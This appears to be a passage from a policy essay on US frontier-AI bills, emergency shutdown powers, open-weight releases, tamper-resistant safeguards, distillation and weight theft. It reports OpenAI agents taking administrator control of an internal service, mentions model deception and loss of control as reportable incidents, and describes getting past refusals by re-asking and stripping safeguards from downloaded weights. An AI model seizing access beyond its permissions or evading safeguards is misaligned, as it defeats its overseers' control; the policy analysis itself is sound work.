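The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. A "frontier developer" is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It is "very large" if they earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

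Every frontier developer would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model before or when deploying it. Large developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department, follow a published safety framework and hire an auditor every year. Only very large developers would need continuous assessment by an outside organization.

A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a level. One that had spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing would stay at the lowest level, where it would not need a framework, an auditor or an outside assessor. That company might be keeping its best model for internal use, where outsiders know least about it. A laboratory owned by a big technology company would find this gap harder to use, because the parent's revenue would normally count.

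The Commerce Department could raise all these thresholds but could not lower them. If training efficiency kept improving at its pre-2023 pace, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation models with 10²⁵ operations in a little over two years. The bill would then not cover some models as capable as those it was written for, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

### Frameworks, verifiers and incident reports

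Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's framework would have to explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally, and protects unpublished weights from theft. California's SB 53 is similar, but the FRONTIER Act would also give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks. A company that broke its own framework could be fined up to $1 million a day.

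The minimum requirements could become the first federal security standard for model weights. But the bill requires the regulations only to "address" each topic, so the requirements could amount to little more than a list of headings.

The yearly auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, while "independent verification organizations" would assess whether the framework is any good. The Commerce Department would license these verifiers, so the bill's licensing system applies to those who check the models rather than to the models themselves. Each very large developer would hire a verifier and give it access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The verifier would report to the company and the government at least every six months, covering internal use as well as released models.

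A verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A dangerous model could pass this test. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, an expected loss of $500 million. If its expected benefits were worth $2 billion, it would pass, even if most of the benefits went to the developer and its customers while everyone else suffered most of the damage. Carpenter and Ezell's objection to an FDA for AI also applies, because nobody has good statistics for estimating a probability like that 1%.

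Developers would choose their own verifiers, which gives a verifier a reason to be lenient. To offset this, the bill would revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But the verifier would be immune from nearly all lawsuits, so it would have less to fear from a mistake than an ordinary professional adviser does.

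If the verifier recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them. The verifier would have a week after that to say whether the response was enough. The bill does not expressly require the developer to make the changes, although the regulations might. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill provides no comparable step for a model that failed the verifier's standard without posing an imminent risk.

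Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers theft of weights or unauthorized access to them, loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some kinds of deception by a model. Only the clause on deception makes an exception for tests. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes tests from every kind of incident it covers and gives developers 15 days to report.

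The 72 hours would start when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. At OpenAI, staff found on July 5 that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that finding was enough to establish a reasonable belief that OpenAI had lost control of a frontier model, a report would have been due on July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI could argue that it had not lost control because the agents were still inside its own systems, and the bill does not define "loss of control".

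Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from using their models internally every three months, or on another schedule that the under secretary accepts. California already requires such summaries, which can arrive after a model has been released.

An earlier House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), concerns incident reporting, as its title indicates. The federal government would need a separate power to act on a report.

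### How the secretary could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could therefore halt a training run, bar the developer's staff from using a finished model, or stop a release. Neither a deployment license nor the AI Kill Switch Act would let officials act that early.

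A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The model must also contribute in one of several ways, such as helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A popular chatbot that would help almost anyone design a pathogen could meet this definition before anyone had used it to cause harm, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the government might have to wait until people had died.

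The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might instead insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", that the disaster is about to happen, because otherwise the word would exclude almost nothing. The choice of reading matters because the power could stop a company's main product.

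The secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. Normally the secretary would first give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, but could skip this step if there was no time. The order would bind the developer as soon as it was delivered. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

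A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To keep the model offline longer, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making new findings each time. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and a person who broke one deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. But apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days in June. Under this bill, the secretary could impose and withdraw a provisional order of that length without any court examining the evidence. The delay in court review might also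 be a legal weakness. Mark and Scher list prompt court review among the conditions for requiring permission before speech, and a developer could argue that an order against publishing a model restricts speech.

In other ways, Anthropic would have been better off in June under the FRONTIER Act. An order would have to describe the source of the danger, the conditions for lifting the restrictions and any correction that would satisfy the government. The secretary could limit it to certain users, uses or means of access, so officials worried about one method of hacking would not have to cut off everyone. The department's letter about Fable 5 left Anthropic to work out most of this in negotiations.

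The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued in any other way, so the department could not simply send another export letter for the same reason, though it might still send one for a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign military would use the model. This clause could limit the shutdown orders in the AI Kill Switch Act if both bills became law, unless Congress added a cross-reference.

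### Copies, storage and the first 18 months

An emergency order would cover versions of the model made by further training, compression or merging with another model, as well as later models trained largely on the original's outputs. A company could not avoid an order by renaming a slightly modified model. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them on the restricted activity. That last group probably includes a cloud company hosting the model.

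The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop a developer from publishing a model, because the bill's definition of deployment includes giving others a model to copy or modify. It would not bind a thief, or a stranger who had independently downloaded published weights.

The bill also treats stored weights inconsistently. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes danger from a model's "storage", but the power to issue orders covers only development, deployment and internal use. If a finished model sat unused on a badly protected server, the secretary could forbid the company to use it, but that would not prevent theft. The secretary could more plausibly forbid further training until security improved, but only after finding that the training itself posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

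The secretary would have this power as soon as the bill became law, long before the system for collecting evidence was ready. The department would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. It would then have to license a verifier, and the largest developers would have up to a year after that to hire one. If the department and the developers used all the time available, regular outside assessments would begin at least 18 months after enactment. Until then, the secretary would rely on company reports, voluntary government tests and warnings from competitors, much as officials did in June.

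### What the states could still do

The June draft limited preemption of state laws to three years. The July bill removes that limit, so the restriction on states would be permanent unless Congress repealed it. But the bill restricts states only on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. In these areas, states could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. They could still make rules to protect children, enforce laws that apply to every kind of business, and regulate how organizations use AI.

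California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly cover disclosure and incident reports. Whether all of their provisions would survive depends on the meaning of "new", which the bill does not define. The word might cover only obligations that states create after the federal law passes, or any obligation that goes beyond federal law.

The bill would prevent a state from creating its own deployment license for catastrophic risk, because the restriction on audits expressly covers any requirement for approval before a release. A state could apparently still require a working kill switch, or ban releases that pose an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have done, because neither is a form of disclosure, auditing or reporting. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal rules by choosing to receive the companies' reports and suing to collect fines.

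### Other ways to block a release

On June 10, 2026, six weeks before the FRONTIER Act's introduction, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a legal power to block dangerous releases. Anthropic also published a policy framework that combined compulsory independent testing with a government power to block or delay deployment, according to Quartz (2026). It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer had at least $500 million in AI revenue or spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development.

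The framework named biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI development as the dangers to test for. The last of these happens mostly inside companies, which use their models to build better ones, so a power to block deployment would come too late to prevent it. Compulsory tests might still reveal the danger.

In September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a Senate bill with a similar power, according to a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others familiar with the talks. Stan (2026) relayed the report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under the bill, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government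 could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. If companies ran the tests and officials had to accept the results, the power to block a release would depend on the companies reporting them honestly. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, a narrower set of dangers than Anthropic's. The duty to design models safely would apply before release, but the reported power to stop a model would not cover training or internal use.

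Anthropic also circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have required licenses for the organizations that evaluated models, and it would have overridden some state laws.

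| Proposal | Evidence needed | Who decides | Role of the courts | When the power begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | A present or impending catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Review after a final order | During development, before internal use |
| Anthropic's framework and Amodei's essay, June | A catastrophic risk, with compulsory independent tests | The government | Not specified in reports; Amodei wanted safeguards against arbitrary use | Before release |
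| Senate talks, September | A judgment that the model is unsafe; standard unsettled | The government | The company can challenge a block | Before release |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | The government must persuade a court first | Before release |

The order in which officials and judges act matters most for open weights. Suppose a tester warns the government on Friday that a model can help make a biological weapon, and the developer plans to publish its weights on Monday. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could forbid publication that weekend and defend the decision later. Under Anthropic's October draft, government lawyers would have to convince a judge by Monday. Judges can issue temporary orders very quickly, but this one would have to assess unfamiliar technical evidence, and if the judge refused, the release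 could not be undone once people had downloaded the weights. A few days' delay in getting an order would matter less for a hosted model, because the developer could still withdraw it.

Requiring officials to go to court first protects companies from officials who are mistaken or acting for political reasons. A judge might well have refused to order the Fable 5 shutdown, for example. Anthropic's argument for this is good, though the company has an obvious interest in making it. As a compromise, officials could be allowed to block a release immediately for a few days while a court examined the evidence. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review is much longer than a court would need for that.

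### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

AI safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim said it would arguably make blocking a dangerous release legally harder, and that passing a weak law could prevent a stronger one later.

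The comparison with the FRONTIER Act is fair on the points in the table. Anthropic's draft required a court's agreement before the government could act, and it did not require evaluators to have licenses. The claim that it would be worse than existing law is harder to assess, because nobody has established what power the government has now. In June, the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline by letter, without going to a judge. Replacing that improvised power with a court procedure would make it harder to block a release, but a court might have found the power illegal anyway.

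Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft only put the company's existing ideas into legislative language. He wrote that Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices and that it did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted the reply and found it inadequate. Mowshowitz argued that a company that circulates a bill shows legislators what it is asking for, so they learn from an incomplete draft how little it would accept. This is a reasonable account of how negotiations work, whatever Anthropic intended.

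The preemption clause was harder for Anthropic to defend. In June, the company had urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). It had wanted any preemption to be "surgical", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. After the leak, the company admitted that the October wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, Stanciuc reported.

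The dispute may also have affected the Senate talks. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that by late October, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear which terms Anthropic opposed. If the report is accurate, Anthropic was helping to delay the kind of power to block releases that it had publicly asked for.

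At the end of November, Amodei again asked Congress to regulate all frontier developers. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. On December 7, Amodei conceded that the company had made mistakes with the October draft. He said he had not read it and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

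In the same statement, Amodei promised that Anthropic would support compulsory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and blocking releases on safety grounds. It would also support waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a translation of the statement in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei wrote that federal law should be mainly a floor, leaving states free to adopt stricter rules. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling on state rules for disclosure, audits and incident reports, so Anthropic would have to seek changes to that bill as well as to its own.

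## Weights that were published, leaked or stolen

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop an American company from publishing a model. On July 27, 2026, four days after the bill was introduced, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, and US law could do little to prevent it. K3 came close to the best hosted models, and US officials wanted to restrict it, so its release is a fairly clear example of what a government can still do about published weights.

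### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and promised to release the weights by July 27 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*). Within days, demand exceeded the company's computing power and it stopped accepting new subscriptions. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggested that giving the weights away made practical sense, since other companies could then run K3 on their own chips. Moonshot released the weights on schedule (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which takes about 21 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, or three and a half hours over a 1-gigabit one.

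How close K3 came to the best hosted models depends on the task. Moonshot AI conceded that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On the 35 benchmarks the company published, K3 beat Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the leading models. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the hosted version before the weights were released (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test used 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading models were able to run code of their choosing on the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, but K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while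 the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given a way in, although their simulation had no human defenders.

Moonshot AI's license for K3 is a private contract, unlike a government's deployment license. Moonshot AI says anyone may use the model internally or build it into a product for end users. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. According to the newsletter Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models earns more than that. Willison found that seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of its release.

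K3 needs a big server. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the vLLM project, which makes a free program for running models, recommends a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. K3 needs at least 16 of Nvidia's earlier B200 chips, because a standard server with eight has about 1.4 terabytes of chip memory, less than the weights alone take up. Few hobbyists could afford this hardware, but a mid-sized company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent it.

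### After the download

If Moonshot AI had discovered a serious danger in K3 on July 28, it would have had no way, short of a lawsuit, to stop a company from running the model on its own computers. Running the model requires only the weights and a program such as vLLM, which anyone can modify, so a user could delete any built-in check for permission.

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness, ban users or withdraw the model. The analysis describes these options as "lost permanently". Legislators have mostly accepted this. California limited SB 1047's shutdown duty to copies and derivatives that a developer controls, and Ted Lieu has said that his AI Kill Switch Act, as written,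 would not affect open-weight models.

Published weights can also become more dangerous after an official has approved them. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. According to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model, and further training alone more than doubled the scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai wrote that the ability had developed "faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed publishing the new weights for two weeks to strengthen their safeguards. An official who had tested GLM-5.2 in June would have badly underestimated what two more months of training could do. Nobody could stop outsiders from trying to get a similar improvement out of the published GLM-5.2, though they would need good data, skill and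 a lot of computing power.

A developer can lose control of its weights without publishing them. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people were already sharing the files directly with one another, so there was no central server to shut down. By the middle of March, a volunteer programmer had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley complained to Meta that June, three months before they proposed licensing. A license might not have helped, because an official would have seen a plan to share a research model with approved researchers, which would have seemed cautious.

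The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had posted a compressed version of an older Mistral model online. Neither Meta nor Mistral got the leaked copies back. Both leaks began with people whom the developer or its customer had trusted with the weights, so no hacking was required. Developers that put frontier models on partners' servers take the same kind of risk, although they presumably choose those partners more carefully.

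### Whom a government can still reach

A government that cannot delete a copy of the weights may still be able to regulate the people who use it. Hugging Face can delete a download page, which inconveniences casual users but does little about copies elsewhere. Cloud companies are more useful to a regulator because they have customers and money to lose. Ordinary businesses tend to obey the law and worry about being sued. Anyone running a model as large as K3 also needs a supplier of chips, which a government may be able to regulate.

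US officials considered using most of these. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in 2025 the White House considered an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and circulated draft rules under its supply-chain powers. Security agencies considered an advisory discouraging businesses from using the models. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four ideas, but K3 revived the discussion.

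According to Just Security, later suggestions included emergency economic powers, a ban on Chinese models in government systems and warning letters from financial regulators. Another was to apply export controls to what American companies import, which the site called "puzzling". Using the Entity List is puzzling for the same reason, because it restricts what Americans send to a listed company, and Americans who download K3 are receiving something. Axios nevertheless reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access. Moonshot AI's license might contribute to that, because large hosting companies need an agreement with Moonshot AI, and a government could make such an agreement legally risky. A company that runs K3 only for its own staff needs no agreement, so it would be much less exposed.

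Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, thought downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is probably true of private use, but an imperfect ban could still change what most companies do. One source told Axios to expect something "slower and more durable" than a ban, through procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on American users. Regulators would still have trouble with products built on modified copies. PBS reported that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged basing its latest product on one of Moonshot AI's open models. A customer could easily use such a product without knowing where the underlying model came from.

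The threats escalated in late July, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that copied American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A White House official also accused Moonshot AI of using banned Nvidia chips to build K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the US government had begun investigating Chinese AI companies' access to chips, but that an official described the talks about blacklisting Moonshot AI as preliminary.

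There was reason to doubt that the government would act. It had already held off listing the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with China, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026) in June. The White House's voluntary framework for frontier models, completed in August, does not restrict open models after their release. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy called the framework the wrong tool for models like K3. A voluntary framework gives a company in Beijing little reason to cooperate. The administration's policy on Chinese open models was still far from settled at that point.

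### The case for open weights

Some of the officials' critics thought restricting open models would be a mistake even if it worked. David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs open models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have at least as strong an interest in seeing those models restricted.

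Open weights make customers independent of a supplier's kill switch, but they also make it harder for officials to withdraw a model. In June, an American order cut off all Fable 5 users worldwide. Nobody can do that to a company running K3 on its own servers. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese models to become an attractive backup for some uses, especially when their weights are open. AISI, which does not sell models, also considers it a benefit that a provider cannot change or retire an open model.

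Privacy is another benefit of published weights, since a company that hosts its own model does not have to send its data to a developer. They also help researchers, because some safety research, including some by AISI's own staff, requires the weights, and outsiders cannot do it through an API alone.

Both sides have evidence on whether open weights help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate July's breach after commercial models refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic, Papadatos, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, which often run old software they can't easily replace. But Hugging Face's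 experience shows that defenders sometimes need a model without filters at such short notice that they have no time to apply for one.

Most of these benefits do not depend on having the newest model. A business that wants privacy and a stable supplier can usually manage with weights that are six months behind. The argument for publishing weights is therefore strong for open models in general, but weaker for the few that are far ahead in a dangerous capability. Developers could also meet part of the defenders' need by approving security teams to use unfiltered hosted models before an emergency, although those teams would again depend on a supplier.

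### Safeguards inside the weights

The usual safeguards on a model do not survive modification, which makes publishing its weights much less safe. Filters run on the developer's servers, so they are not included with the weights. Refusal training is part of the weights but is often easy to get around or undo. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking a few more times. CAISI, the US testing institute, found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models, but added that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are.

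Researchers have tried to build stronger safeguards. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker retraining the model to restore a dangerous ability, and adjusted the weights during training so that such retraining would achieve less. They reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of further training. Qi and colleagues then tested this defense and others in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that small changes to the attack, such as different training settings, could defeat them. This is a familiar problem in security, where a defense tested only against its inventors' attacks may be much weaker than it looks.

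*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere, took the simpler approach of keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The researchers used a list of keywords to flag documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then a classifier to select which of those to remove from the training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times better than earlier methods that tried to remove knowledge after training, and there was no noticeable loss in the models' other abilities.

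The protection fails if the user supplies the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a search engine. It also probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers about dangerous viruses and still have a useful model, but skill at finding flaws in code is hard to separate from skill at writing it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers and their collaborators, describes a training method that tries to concentrate unwanted knowledge in one part of the weights so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. Recovering the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with an earlier removal method. But the largest model tested had about 250 million parameters. K3 is roughly 11,000 times as large, so the result may not carry over.

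OpenAI instead measured how dangerous a modified copy could become. Before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The modified model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company did not consider highly dangerous in either field. Licensing officials should want this kind of evidence before open weights are published, though GLM-5.3 shows how quickly better training methods can make it partly out of date.

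As of July 2026, AISI thought that several measures in combination could meaningfully reduce the risk and that no current approach guaranteed safety.

### Four months or seven

Deployment controls on the best hosted models keep an ability out of general circulation only until open models catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed closed models by an average of four months on the group's general index of capability. Epoch AI found that the gap in index points was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An estimate from October 2025 had put the average gap at around three months.

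Estimates for hacking are a little longer:

| Source | Open model | Comparable closed model or date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Best closed models 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

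AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its results suggest the gap narrowed. Epoch AI's later estimate doesn't continue that trend, but the two groups use different tests, so a difference of a month or two between them means little. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities matched those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

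AISI cautions against using its figures to predict how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open model was level with closed models from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. All of these figures measure the gap from a closed model's release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, so open models are further behind what developers have internally than these figures suggest.

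AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare, while they have the best models and attackers mostly don't. A few months is not long, since few of the bugs that Anthropic disclosed in the spring had been fixed by late May. Patches can also help attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public in the browser's code, but had not yet been sent to users, to create working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

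Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Distillation

A model's abilities can spread without anyone copying its weights, through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used this method to turn the smallest version of the leaked LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca. They paid less than $500 for 52,000 examples from one of OpenAI's models and less than $100 for the training. Alpaca followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did, but its knowledge was far more limited. Distillation works best when the model being trained is already good.

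The practice has since grown to an industrial scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy programmer might produce in ordinary use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding such accounts among legitimate ones to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", PBS reported.

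In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot AI of distilling Fable 5 to make K3. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation but called covert copying on an industrial scale unacceptable, according to Axios. Fable 5 probably did not contribute most of K3's abilities, because the public could use it only for three days in June and again from July 1, and K3 launched on July 16. Fable 5's answers could still have improved K3 in the last stage of training, and Moonshot AI could have used earlier Claude models for longer.

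The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training on another model's answers, might explain K3's weakness at hacking. If Fable 5's filters blocked requests about hacking, anyone collecting its answers would have had few examples of hacking to train on. This is a hypothesis, and Moonshot AI may instead have spent less effort on the skill. If the hypothesis is correct, filters on a hosted model also give some protection against misuse of models trained on its answers.

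Distillation is also the only route in this section that a kill switch can interrupt, because it requires repeated queries to the model, whereas a thief has to copy the weights only once. Closing the distiller's accounts prevents further queries, but the distiller keeps the answers already collected.

### Theft

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels, each according to the attackers it should be able to stop:

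| Level | Attackers | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading spy agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
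| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable agencies | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The most expensive training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so an operation at the fourth level would cost a government much less than training a frontier model itself. RAND recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer employees access and restricting the interfaces through which the weights could leave. It judged that security at the fifth level was not yet achievable and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

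Developers have claimed much less than that. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted protections meant to stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Just before the release, it had revised its policy so that these protections did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, whom RAND's third level includes. It did not claim that it could keep out the most capable states. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended RAND's fourth level for models that could fully automate AI research, but this was advice for the whole industry and did not describe the company's own security.

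Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The nearest case may be NovelAI, a small company whose code repositories hackers broke into in October 2022. Files that circulated afterwards included its image-generating models. The best-documented theft from a frontier developer involved trade secrets other than weights. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers. Over about a year, he had pasted confidential material into a notes app, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Weights are far bigger than documents, so limits on outgoing data would be more effective against a similar upload of a model, but they would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

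How much a thief gains from stealing a model's weights depends partly on the gap between open and closed models. If an open model will match the stolen one in four months, the thief mostly gains a four-month lead. A model like Mythos Preview, which is much further ahead at one dangerous skill, is a better target. Neither a license nor a kill switch makes such a model less tempting to steal, and a license that delays its release may give thieves more time to steal it while it is still ahead of any model they can download.

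### A model loose on many networks

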